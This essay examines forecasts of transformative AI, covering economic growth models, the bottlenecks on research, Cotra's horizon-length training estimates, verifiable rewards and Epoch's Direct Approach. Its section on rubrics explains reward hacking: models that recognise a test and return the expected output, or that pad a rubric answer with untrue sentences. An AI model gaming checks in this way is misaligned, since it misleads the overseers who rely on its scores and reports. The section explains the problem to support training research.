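Here K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A is how many machines one machine can build in a year. Suppose a machine can build half of another machine each year, and the economy puts 40% of its output into building more. The stock then grows by 20% a year, before allowing for wear. If A also rises over time, growth keeps speeding up. They conclude that under almost any standard assumptions, automating the production of goods and services would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research.

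Land and raw materials would slow this down, but probably not by enough to prevent a tenfold acceleration. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income. In a version of the model with a 5% share for land, a fixed workforce and technology that improves by 1% a year, growth is about 1.5% before automation and 20% after it. This version assumes that firms can partly make up for scarce land with more machines. If they couldn't, land would eventually stop growth, although Trammell and Korinek think this limit is a long way off. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

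Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap an AI worker would have to be. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, the hardware for one worker costs about 15,000 dollars at 2023 prices. At that price, their model gives growth of over 30% a year as long as the economy saves at least a fifth of its output, which is ordinary for a rich country. If it takes ten times as many operations, the hardware costs 150,000 dollars and the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast. This obstacle should shrink as chips get cheaper. But the calculation leaves out robot bodies, and a single industrial robot for spot welding costs around 100,000 dollars. An AI that can do only remote work avoids that expense but leaves people with all the physical work, which brings back the bottleneck.

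It would also take time to make enough copies. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual people. The world has more than three billion workers, so those copies would add less than half a percent to the labour force. But it has only about 10 million researchers, so the same chips could double the research workforce. An automated researcher could therefore have a large effect while AI workers were still scarce, which is a good reason to take it seriously as a separate candidate.

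### How much research would tenfold growth take?

Economists often describe the growth of technology with an equation of this form:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

In this equation g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the current level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.75, doubling the research effort makes technology grow only 1.7 times as fast. Making it grow ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21, times the effort, and the thirtyfold speed-up in the example of the sixty-year technology takes about 93 times.

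The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, their estimates imply that λ/β is about a third, so research effort has to grow roughly three times as fast as technology to keep progress steady. If technology improves by 1% a year, effort must grow by about 3% a year. If technology improves by 10% a year, effort must grow by about 33% a year, and after ten years the economy would need about 17 times as much research effort as today.

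Computers might supply the necessary research effort for a while. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing capacity behind their estimate of 10 million virtual researchers has doubled about every ten months for six years. If that continued and every chip did research, total effort would reach 21 times today's level in under four years and would keep growing much faster than 33% a year. But people would still have to build the chips, and eventually there wouldn't be enough people. With λ/β at a third and people still needed for production, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

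An automated researcher could therefore cause a burst of very fast progress and then leave growth only slightly higher than before. Whether it does depends on λ/β. Once machines do the research, a richer economy can fund more of it. If λ is larger than β, each advance raises output enough to fund the extra research that makes the next one come sooner, and growth explodes. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why the ratio could be higher for AI than the historical record suggests. For example, expanding a human research workforce means hiring less able people, whereas a developer can copy the best model. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about three fifths, still below the 1 needed for growth to explode. If neither field benefited much from discoveries elsewhere, the ratio appears to be about 5 for computer chips alone, and it is above 1 for software efficiency.

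They also point out that a burst might be enough, because machines that can do all productive work are possible in principle and automated researchers would probably develop them sooner. The automated researcher would then be transformative because it led to the automated worker, which is one of the routes Cotra had in mind.

### Waiting for experiments

More researchers don't help much if they are all waiting for results. If a ten-year project requires five years of reading and thinking and five years of experiments, a program that did the reading and thinking instantly would still take five years, which only doubles the pace. A tenfold speed-up would also require cutting the experiments to one year, and a thirtyfold speed-up would require cutting them to four months.

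*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in The Gradient by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, gives the example of research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI summarises the papers, people still have to do the pipetting before anyone can write the next paper. A robot could remove that bottleneck, but it could not make cells divide faster or show within a month what a drug does to patients over five years.

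Laboratories can often save time by running experiments in parallel, such as testing a thousand compounds at once, but not when the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last. Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme case in which the growth rate of technology approaches a ceiling however many researchers there are. Automated research would then bring growth up to that ceiling sooner, but not above it. The ceiling might rise as technology improved, for instance if simulations replaced slow experiments, but they consider this speculative for now.

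The bottleneck could also be information from ordinary economic activity. Engineers learn a lot from factories that break down and customers who return products, and even a million virtual engineers can't learn from a factory that nobody has built yet. If this is the bottleneck, research couldn't speed up much more than the economy as a whole, and the automated researcher would depend on the automated worker.

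### The dispute over explosive growth

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defines "explosive growth" as 30% a year and argues that history gives no strong reason to rule it out. Ten thousand years ago the world economy took about 3,000 years to double, and it now doubles every 20 to 30 years. Some economists explain the acceleration by a feedback loop, in which new ideas, such as better farming methods, supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. AI that could generate ideas and put them into practice would restore the loop, because new ideas would pay for more AI systems.

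Davidson acknowledges that the early data are very uncertain. Many economists instead explain the Industrial Revolution as a one-off change in how people produced things, which gives less reason to expect another acceleration. Davidson also regards unexpected bottlenecks, such as slow experiments or the extraction of raw materials, as one of the strongest objections. He puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more, with a central estimate of about 25%. If human-level AI arrives early enough in the century, he thinks the chance is above a third.

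Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident, putting the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They complain that critics rarely quantify their objections. Energy or land may well limit growth at some point, but the objection matters here only if that limit is below 30% a year. They take regulation more seriously, but expect it to be only partly effective, like nuclear arms control, because countries would have strong reasons to use the technology.

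Under Cotra's deployment clause, regulation could delay explosive growth without delaying transformative AI. Slow experiments and scarce land could delay both, because they would limit growth even if everyone wanted to use the software.

The essay in The Gradient relies on the Baumol effect. When productivity rises in some industries and stagnates in others, people spend a growing share of their income on the stagnant ones, which limit the growth of the whole economy. Manufacturing and farming have become far more productive, for example, while health care and education have become relatively expensive. In the essay's example, an economy produces only opinion articles and buildings, and making the writing a hundred times faster only doubles its size. This result matches the row in the table where half the tasks become free and nobody moves.

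Ramani and Wang doubt that anyone will soon build AI able to do all work, including research, or that people will let it into the industries that matter most, though they don't deny that such AI could accelerate growth. Some of their technical doubts have held up poorly. For example, they warned that high-quality text for training might run out by 2026, but models are still improving quickly. Another of their points would apply even if the technology were perfect. People may pay extra for teaching, art or care because a human provides it, and no program can automate that. How much this would slow growth depends on the share of spending that goes to such services, which nobody can know in advance.

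Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the work on weak links, expects AI to be very important but its effect on growth to come late. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth won't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that Jones holds this view even though he accepts that AI's abilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to.

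In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth rises from about 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in about 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do. Infinite income is impossible, but simulated growth would pass 30% on the way there, reaching Cotra's threshold within a few decades even though the model was built to show why bottlenecks slow growth.

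The historical part of this work is less secure than the logic. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a method they call heroic. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

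Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. But an online exchange about one forecast suggests that the two sides sometimes have different machines in mind. An amateur forecaster estimated a 57% probability that human-level AI would not be transformative, by multiplying a 90% chance of no global catastrophe, a 70% chance of no extraordinary growth and a 90% chance of no other change as large as the Industrial Revolution. A critic replied that even 10% would be hard to justify, because factories could produce intelligent labour, which could then improve robots and build solar panels. In sunny places, the critic added, solar panels repay the energy used to make them in about a year.

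The forecaster answered that the estimate was for AI that could do "a significant fraction" of cognitive tasks as well and as cheaply as any human, and that the chance of transformation would be considerably higher for AI that amounted to a better human mind. Both positions fit the complements model. Half of all cognitive tasks is a significant fraction, but automating them might raise output by much less than a factor of two because humans would still be a bottleneck, which automating everything would remove.

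### The tasks that are hardest to list

The effect on growth depends most on the last few tasks to be automated. If σ is 0.5 and workers can move between tasks, output rises a hundredfold when 90% of tasks become free and four hundredfold when 95% do. Someone checking whether a program meets the threshold would therefore need to be most accurate about the few tasks it can't do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may resist automation for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. It is also hard to specify what counts as success in these tasks.

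A fixed list of tasks also goes out of date as people invent new ones. Trammell and Korinek warn that a forecaster who tracks how quickly AI is automating the tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, may substantially underestimate how far away transformative AI is. New jobs keep appearing, often more complex than the old ones, so a program could do every task in the catalogue and still leave people with essential work. They add that human abilities are finite, and a machine that had all of them could do any new task a person could. That makes abilities a better basis than a task list for predicting growth, but it is harder to test whether a program could learn a job that doesn't exist yet than whether it can process an invoice.

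For the automated researcher, the steps that are easiest to score may also matter least. A computer can invert a large matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, and anyone can check the answer. Jones points out that people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

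## From a description of work to a problem a model can be trained on

A developer can't train a model on the instruction "do scientific research as well as a good scientist". Someone first has to turn it into an ML problem, which consists of data or an environment, plus a score. The problem is a transformative ML problem if a model good enough at it could also do the transformative task. A developer can always invent a problem with an exact score, but it is hard to find one where a high score comes with the ability to do the work.

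### What a developer has to specify

Cotra thinks developers can probably train a model with quick feedback when the work comes in short, fairly repetitive pieces and they can define either a training environment or a distribution of training data (the range of examples and how common each kind is). Her estimate of the computation needed for training also includes an effective horizon length, which depends on how long an episode (one complete attempt) lasts and when the model receives its score.

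She doesn't list inputs and outputs as a separate requirement, though her examples imply them. She also doesn't list a standard of success, but a developer needs one because a score can rank two models without showing whether either is good enough. For a transformative task, the standard is in principle the growth threshold, but nobody knows how to convert 30% growth into a loss or a rating.

| What to specify | Customer service calls | A multi-year research programme |
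|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The caller's words in, a reply out | Papers, data and conversations in; plans, experiments and results out |
| Data or environment | Transcripts of recorded calls | Published papers, which leave out most of the work, or real laboratories, which are slow |
| Score | Similarity to a representative's reply, then ratings | No agreed score |
| Length of an episode | A few minutes | Several years |
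| Standard of success | For example, solving as many callers' problems as a person does | Speeding up research enough to raise world growth tenfold |

### Customer service calls

Cotra suggests automating these calls in four steps:

1. Train a language model on a large body of internet text, until it writes grammatical and superficially sensible English in many contexts.
2. Train it further on transcripts of recorded calls, to predict what the representative said.
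3. Connect it to live calls. The model receives a running transcript of the customer's speech and predicts a reply, which software reads aloud. A person can step in when necessary.
4. Collect ratings of the calls from customers or supervisors, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to produce replies that the second one rates highly.

Predicting transcripts gives an exact score for every word, but it rewards the model for copying an ordinary representative, mistakes included. Ratings allow the model to learn to give better replies than those in the transcripts. The second model rates the practice replies because people can't rate millions of them.

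The effective horizon is at most the length of a call. Cotra expects it to be much shorter, because a large part of the training is learning to write sensible English, where feedback comes after about one word. A good reply also usually depends on what the customer just said, not on how the call will end.

Even here the score is a proxy. A caller who receives an undeserved refund may give top marks, so the company would have to include the cost of refunds in the score. But managers of human representatives already have this problem and ways of dealing with it. The more serious limitation is that even a model that handled every call perfectly would hardly change world growth.

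### A research programme

Suppose a developer wanted to train a model to run five-year research programmes, and scored each programme by whether it led to an important discovery. The first score would arrive after five years, and it would depend on funding, rival groups and luck as well as on the model's decisions. Training also consists of a huge number of small improvements, which are hard to detect with scores like these. If one version of the model succeeded in 10% of its programmes and a slightly better version in 11%, the developer would need about 15,000 programmes from each version to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

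Running the model faster than a person thinks can shorten some projects. Cotra imagines a model that proves a theorem or writes a novel by doing the equivalent of a few years of human thinking within hours. A person then judges the result. This wouldn't work for a research programme that has to wait for experiments.

She also describes a way to train a model without using real research. Many copies of the model would live together in rich simulated worlds, competing and cooperating over episodes that last several simulated years, and training would favour the copies that collected the most reward. The hope is that having to outwit one another would make them generally intelligent, as it did humans. OpenAI has tried a small version, training teams to play hide-and-seek, and they worked out strategies that nobody had taught them. A developer could specify the rules and scoring of such a world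 exactly, but nobody could be sure that the winners would be good at chemistry, for example, so the link to economic growth is much weaker.

### The training formula

To convert a horizon length into a training cost, Cotra uses the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. Epoch AI explains that a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is about three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person therefore processes a thousand subjective seconds' worth of text every second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per training example. The rest of the formula, K × P^α, is the number of examples a model with P parameters needs. Cotra uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so a model with twice as many parameters needs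 about 1.7 times as many examples.

The formula multiplies by H because the model has to process everything that happens before the feedback arrives. If someone inserted a blank frame after every frame of a video game, a model learning the game would have to process twice as many frames to learn the same amount.

Cotra thinks H could be very long for a transformative model, because such a model would have to be good at learning. Ordinary training requires far more experience than human learning does. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players reach that level in a few years. Cotra doubts that researchers can design a much more efficient training algorithm by hand. She thinks they would more likely use meta-learning, which trains a model on many different learning problems until it becomes a fast learner itself. Comparing how fast two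 models learn a skill requires giving both time to learn it. Evolution produced fast learners in this way, and each generation took months or years.

Her worked example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need several hours to play a new game well, and she assumes an effective horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Then

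number of examples = 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10

training FLOP = 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25

At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this comes to roughly 200 million dollars. (Her printed calculation has 10^11 where the number of parameters should be, which would give 4 × 10^26 FLOP and nearly 4 billion dollars. Her stated answer of 2 × 10^25 FLOP follows only from 3 × 10^9 parameters.) If feedback arrived after one second instead of an hour, the same model would cost about 65,000 dollars to train.

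### How a vague task becomes a wide range

For a transformative model, Cotra assumes about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She considers any horizon length from one second to several years plausible, so she makes three separate estimates.

| Horizon | Range | Median horizon | Median training FLOP | Cost at 10^17 FLOP per dollar |
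|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 100 trillion dollars |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 300,000 trillion dollars |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 1 billion trillion dollars |

The medians come from combining a range of values for every term, so putting the central values into the formula doesn't reproduce them exactly. Even the cheapest row would have cost more than half of the world's annual output.

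The model is the same size in all three rows. The medians differ by a factor of ten million only because "a transformative task" could mean one with feedback every half minute or one with feedback once a year. Dividing the short-horizon median by 10^16 FLOP and 32 seconds shows that the model would need about 30 trillion examples. The world's roughly 10 million researchers, each completing one project a year, would need three million years to produce that many.

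How much the choice of horizon changes the forecast date depends on how fast effective computation grows. Effective computation is the computation developers can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the forecast, Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has actually grown about 10.7-fold. A ten-million-fold increase takes about 13 years at the rate she expected and about 7 at the actual rate. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the choice of horizon hardly mattered compared with the growth rate. That is fair for a forecast centred on 2050, but seven years is a lot when many forecasters expect the milestone around 2030.

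Most tasks also combine skills with different horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. Cotra reports that people she talked to disagreed about what the average horizon would be. Some expected nearly all the training to consist of predicting the next word or image, with only a little refinement for longer skills. Others thought that perhaps 1% or 10% of the examples would need long horizons. If 1% of the examples have a horizon of a year, the average is at least three and a half days, however short the others are.

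She also tried a compromise, with ten horizons from 1 second to 10^9 seconds, each ten times longer than the last. A share q of the examples has the shortest horizon, a share q of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on, with whatever is left going to the longest. The average is

H = [sum of q × (1 − q)^i × 10^i for i = 0 to 8] + (1 − q)^9 × 10^9

| q | Share of examples with the longest horizon | Effective horizon length |
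|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 0.00005% | 15 minutes |

A q of 0.8 means that what the model learns over short periods carries over well to longer ones, and a q of 0.2 means it carries over badly. Both values seem possible, and nobody can measure q for a task that doesn't yet exist as an ML problem.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, investigates whether better measurements could narrow the range and tentatively concludes that they couldn't. Running a company has feedback loops up to a hundred million times longer than balancing a pole on one's hand, but someone learning to run a company also gets plenty of feedback within days. α should be easier to measure, but published values vary widely, even those from leading laboratories. The most careful measurement for language gave a value of 1 instead of 0.8.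 The post leans towards shorter horizons because developers have repeatedly found ways to turn long tasks into short learning problems.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra describes several such ways. One is imitation, in which a model learns to behave in ways an observer can't easily distinguish from an expert's. The model gets feedback at every step, even if the expert was working towards something years away. But imitation requires detailed records of what experts do, and a published paper contains little of the thinking and failed attempts behind it. Imitation alone also doesn't reward a model for becoming better than the people it copies.

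Human feedback can serve the same purpose. Adults praise children for doing homework, though its benefits come years later, and a supervisor could likewise reward a model for designing a sensible experiment before anyone has run it. This is most efficient when judging the work is simpler than doing it, because a small model can then learn to predict the supervisor's judgment from relatively few examples and score a much larger model's work as often as necessary. But this shortens the horizon only by replacing the result with the supervisor's opinion. In a field where experts can't tell which projects will succeed, the model would learn to propose projects that merely look promising.

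Developers can also build long tasks out of short ones. A person deciding whether to sell a company might reason that the offer is good because the company isn't worth much, and that it isn't worth much because it is unlikely to find many more users. Developers could train a model to take single steps like these, have it combine many of them to reach a decision, and then train it to produce the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way, by searching through possible moves and then learning to predict which ones the search would select. The method works as long as the steps are sound, but it doesn't help with decisions that experienced people get right without being able to explain why.

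Generalisation could make training on long tasks unnecessary. A large model trained on arithmetic with ever longer numbers would probably learn the rules, and could then add numbers longer than any it had seen. Research skills may carry over less well from short tasks to long ones, since knowing how to do a good week's work is different from knowing when to abandon a project after two years.

Even skills that do need long-horizon training may be simple enough to need few examples. Cotra describes a game in which controlling the body is very hard but the long-term strategy is just to keep going left. Suppose a model needs a million examples with a horizon of one step to learn to move, and a hundred examples with a horizon of 10,000 steps to learn which way to go. The average horizon is only about 2 steps. Something similar may have happened when OpenAI trained a program to play the video game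 Dota. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the program beat strong human players with a horizon of about 2 minutes, because it was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy didn't matter much.

Some valuable jobs already have shorter horizons. A venture capitalist examines a company and decides whether to invest, and a lawyer or doctor often deals with a new problem in a few hours. Cotra suggests automating such parts of jobs and leaving long-term relationships to people. This makes training easier but changes the target, because people then remain a bottleneck. She expected all these methods to need a lot of engineering, and thought they could more plausibly shorten horizons to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

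### A lower bar in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) changed the task. She had been picturing a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. She now thought a model would only need to automate most of the work of machine learning research and engineering, as long as this made AI progress many times faster. If people would need ten years to work out how to train an automated scientist, then with AI that sped up their field tenfold, they could do it in one.

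The new bar is more specific, and it is lower for two reasons. A model for one field can be smaller than a model for all of them, and AI development seems unusually suitable for training with short horizons. Developers have plenty of public and private code to train on, and could even record programmers' keystrokes. Cotra also points out that most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in its code, whereas a biology paper shows less of the reasoning behind its experiment. A model that only had to speed up AI research wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. She still saw no sign that developers could cheaply train models that learn that efficiently, but she expected them to arrive later, with help from AI that would by then be speeding up the research.

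She therefore gave significant weight to a possibility she had mostly neglected, that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second, would be enough with comparatively little refinement afterwards. She also found that her 2020 figure for computation per dollar had been almost ten times too low. A smaller correction pushed her forecast later, because setting α to 1 means large models need more data. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and her median date moved from about 2050 to about 2040.

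The change makes the ML problem easier to state but adds a step to the argument about growth, because a program that automates AI research must first produce the automated scientist. Other forecasters have since gone further in the same direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the AI Futures Model, which predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. This definition depends on the company's preferences and doesn't include a growth rate.

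### Rewards that a program can check

Software has also become easier to train on since 2022, because developers now heavily use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Cotra had already suggested rewarding models for code that runs and passes its tests.

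In a common version of the method, the model attempts each problem many times. Suppose it makes 16 attempts and 4 pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the failures less likely, in proportion to 0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model must therefore already be able to solve each problem occasionally, which seriously limits the method's use for research, where the most valuable problems are those nobody has solved.

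A verifiable reward does not by itself shorten the horizon. If the model writes 30,000 words of reasoning before giving its answer, the only score comes after more than two subjective hours, which is in Cotra's medium range. Developers can still train this way because the model has already learned so much from predicting text that it needs relatively few of these long examples. This looks more like the mixture with q at 0.8 than the one with q at 0.2, at least for mathematics and programming.

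The results have been good where checking is easy. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with greater use of reinforcement learning, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models can complete easily checked software tasks about 20 times longer than those they can complete in a standard test suite. Its author had expected a gap of only about 4 times. The two sets of tasks may differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that whether models can do a task now depends strongly on how easily a program can check the work.

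*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls the loss on predicting text an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this loss doesn't measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning.

### Rubrics, and how models exploit a score

Most research and office work has no answer that a program can look up. For such work, developers can use rubrics, lists of things a good answer should contain, each worth a number of points. A rubric for a review of the evidence on a drug might give three points for covering the largest trials, two for reporting how uncertain the results are and one for mentioning who paid for them. A second model checks each item, and the share of points earned becomes the reward. An answer that did everything except report the uncertainty would score 4/6, or 0.67.

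Rubrics allow models to be trained on much more of the economy's work, since experts can write one for almost any document. But the points reflect what experts expect good work to look like. A research proposal can earn all of them and still lead to no useful results, while one with an idea its graders had never considered may earn few. An episode takes hours instead of years because the rubric doesn't measure whether the research succeeded.

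Training can also teach a model to raise its score without achieving the real aim. A model can pass a test of its code by recognising the test and returning the expected output. It can satisfy a rubric by adding a sentence for each item, true or not, or by writing in a style that the grading model prefers. Training reinforces whatever earns points, so a trick that the model finds once by chance can become its usual behaviour.

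The danger is greatest on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every good solution and 1% of bad ones. If the model solves half of its problems, then out of 1,000 attempts the checker accepts 500 good solutions and 5 bad ones, and training works well. If the model solves only one in a thousand, the checker accepts 1 good solution and about 10 bad ones, so more than 90% of the rewards go to mistakes or tricks. A score reliable enough to train a competent assistant may therefore fail for a model attempting frontier research. Developers can add hidden tests, rewrite rubrics and have people inspect samples, but each of these requires some of the slow, expensive judgment that the score was meant to replace.

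### What training runs use now

The amounts of computation in Cotra's table looked implausibly large in 2020, and in raw numbers they still do. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some of the most capable in the world (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN in the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another commenter there notes that the largest models may have used more. Cotra's short-horizon median is 100,000 times higher than 10^26 FLOP.

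But her medians assume the methods of 2020, and training has become much more efficient since then. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. To compare the figures, we need to estimate how much computation it would have taken to train an equally good model in 2020. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, that amount is 10^26 × r^6 after six years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that r is about 6. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective uses 3, and puts Cotra's own assumption at about 1.3.

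| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over six years | 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms | Cotra's short-horizon median is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5 | 5 × 10^26 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 730 | 7 × 10^28 | 140 |
| 6 | 47,000 | 5 × 10^30 | 2 |

With sixfold gains, an ordinary leading model of 2026 is already within a factor of two of the short-horizon median, but thousands of times below the medium-horizon median. With threefold gains, it is well below both.

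Cotra assumed slow gains partly because the transformative task had no exact definition. The studies available to her measured progress on narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which researchers could work on directly. They couldn't work directly on a transformative task, so she expected progress on it to be slower and to come only ["via proxies"](#).

Astral Codex Ten points out that the main study she used was about image recognition, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, and that gains at the frontier of AI have been faster.

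The sixfold figure measures progress on benchmarks and may overstate progress on work that no benchmark covers. World growth hasn't accelerated, but because of the deployment clause this doesn't refute the short-horizon estimate. The estimate is also a median, which leaves an even chance that the model needs more computation. It would be hard to defend if developers trained models with the equivalent of 10^33 FLOP in 2020 terms, a hundred times the median, and those models still couldn't do most of what a remote worker does.

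## Writing scientific papers as the transformative task: Epoch's Direct Approach

Cotra had to consider feedback times from one second to several years because nobody had stated the research task exactly. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a standard that a judge could apply. Under it, a model can automate science once it writes papers that an expert can't reliably distinguish from those by human scientists. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls their method the Direct Approach because it starts from how well language models predict text and needs no comparison with the brain.

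### Why imitation gives an upper bound

The method assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model made mistakes that human scientists don't make, a judge could use those mistakes to tell it from a scientist. A model that no judge can identify must therefore be at least as competent as the people it imitates. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, relies on the same idea.

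A program can be competent at a task without being able to imitate how people do it. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a program can be very good at Go and still play quite unlike a person. Similarly, a program that made important discoveries but wrote them up in a strange style would fail the test. The computation needed for imitation is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed for competence. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explanation of the method, adds that AI might transform society by some route other than science, which would also lower the true requirement.

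But this is an upper bound on the requirement for transformative AI only if writing convincing papers is enough to transform the economy.

No finite amount of training produces a perfect imitation, so the method needs a measure of how good an imitation is. Barnett and Besiroglu use k-performance, the average amount of output a judge must see before reliably telling a model from a human expert. Their example is a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves, judged by a grandmaster. Most games end well before move 250, so the grandmaster usually couldn't identify the program from a single game, and the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster. The compute used to train it is then an upper bound on the compute needed to train a grandmaster-level program.

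Chess also shows how loose such a bound can be, since programs beat the best humans by searching through huge numbers of moves, without imitating human players. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest measuring how loose the bound is by comparing the method's estimates for noughts and crosses, chess and Go with the computation developers actually needed.

### From loss to a number of tokens

The words and pieces of words that language models predict are called tokens, and a token is on average about three quarters of a word. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a model's average loss per token follows a simple formula, or scaling law:

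L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the excess loss from having too small a model and too little data.

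If E really is the unpredictability of human text, the excess loss equals a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = sum of p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x)) over all possible continuations x

Here p(x) is how often human writers continue with x, and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. The KL divergence is also the average rate at which an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, gathers evidence from human text. Suppose that at some point in a paper, human scientists would write "however" 4% of the time and the model 2% of the time. If the word appears, the odds that the author is human double. If another word appears, the odds fall by about 2%. When the author is human, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.008 on average, and the judge adds up these changes over all the tokens.

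A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is 2.20. One time in ten the judge stops at the wrong answer, so the average movement towards the right one is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. Dividing this by the movement per token gives the expected number of tokens:

tokens an ideal judge needs = 1.76 / excess loss

Human judges don't know the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people collect the same evidence more slowly by a constant factor s, which they call the slowdown. A human judge then needs s times as many tokens:

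k = s × 1.76 / excess loss

### The computation for one paper

DeepMind's Chinchilla, the model that gave the scaling law its usual name, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original constants are A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so

excess loss = 406/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 411/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

An ideal judge would identify Chinchilla after about 7 tokens, or five words. At Epoch AI's median slowdown estimate of 53, a human judge would need about 380 tokens, or a long paragraph.

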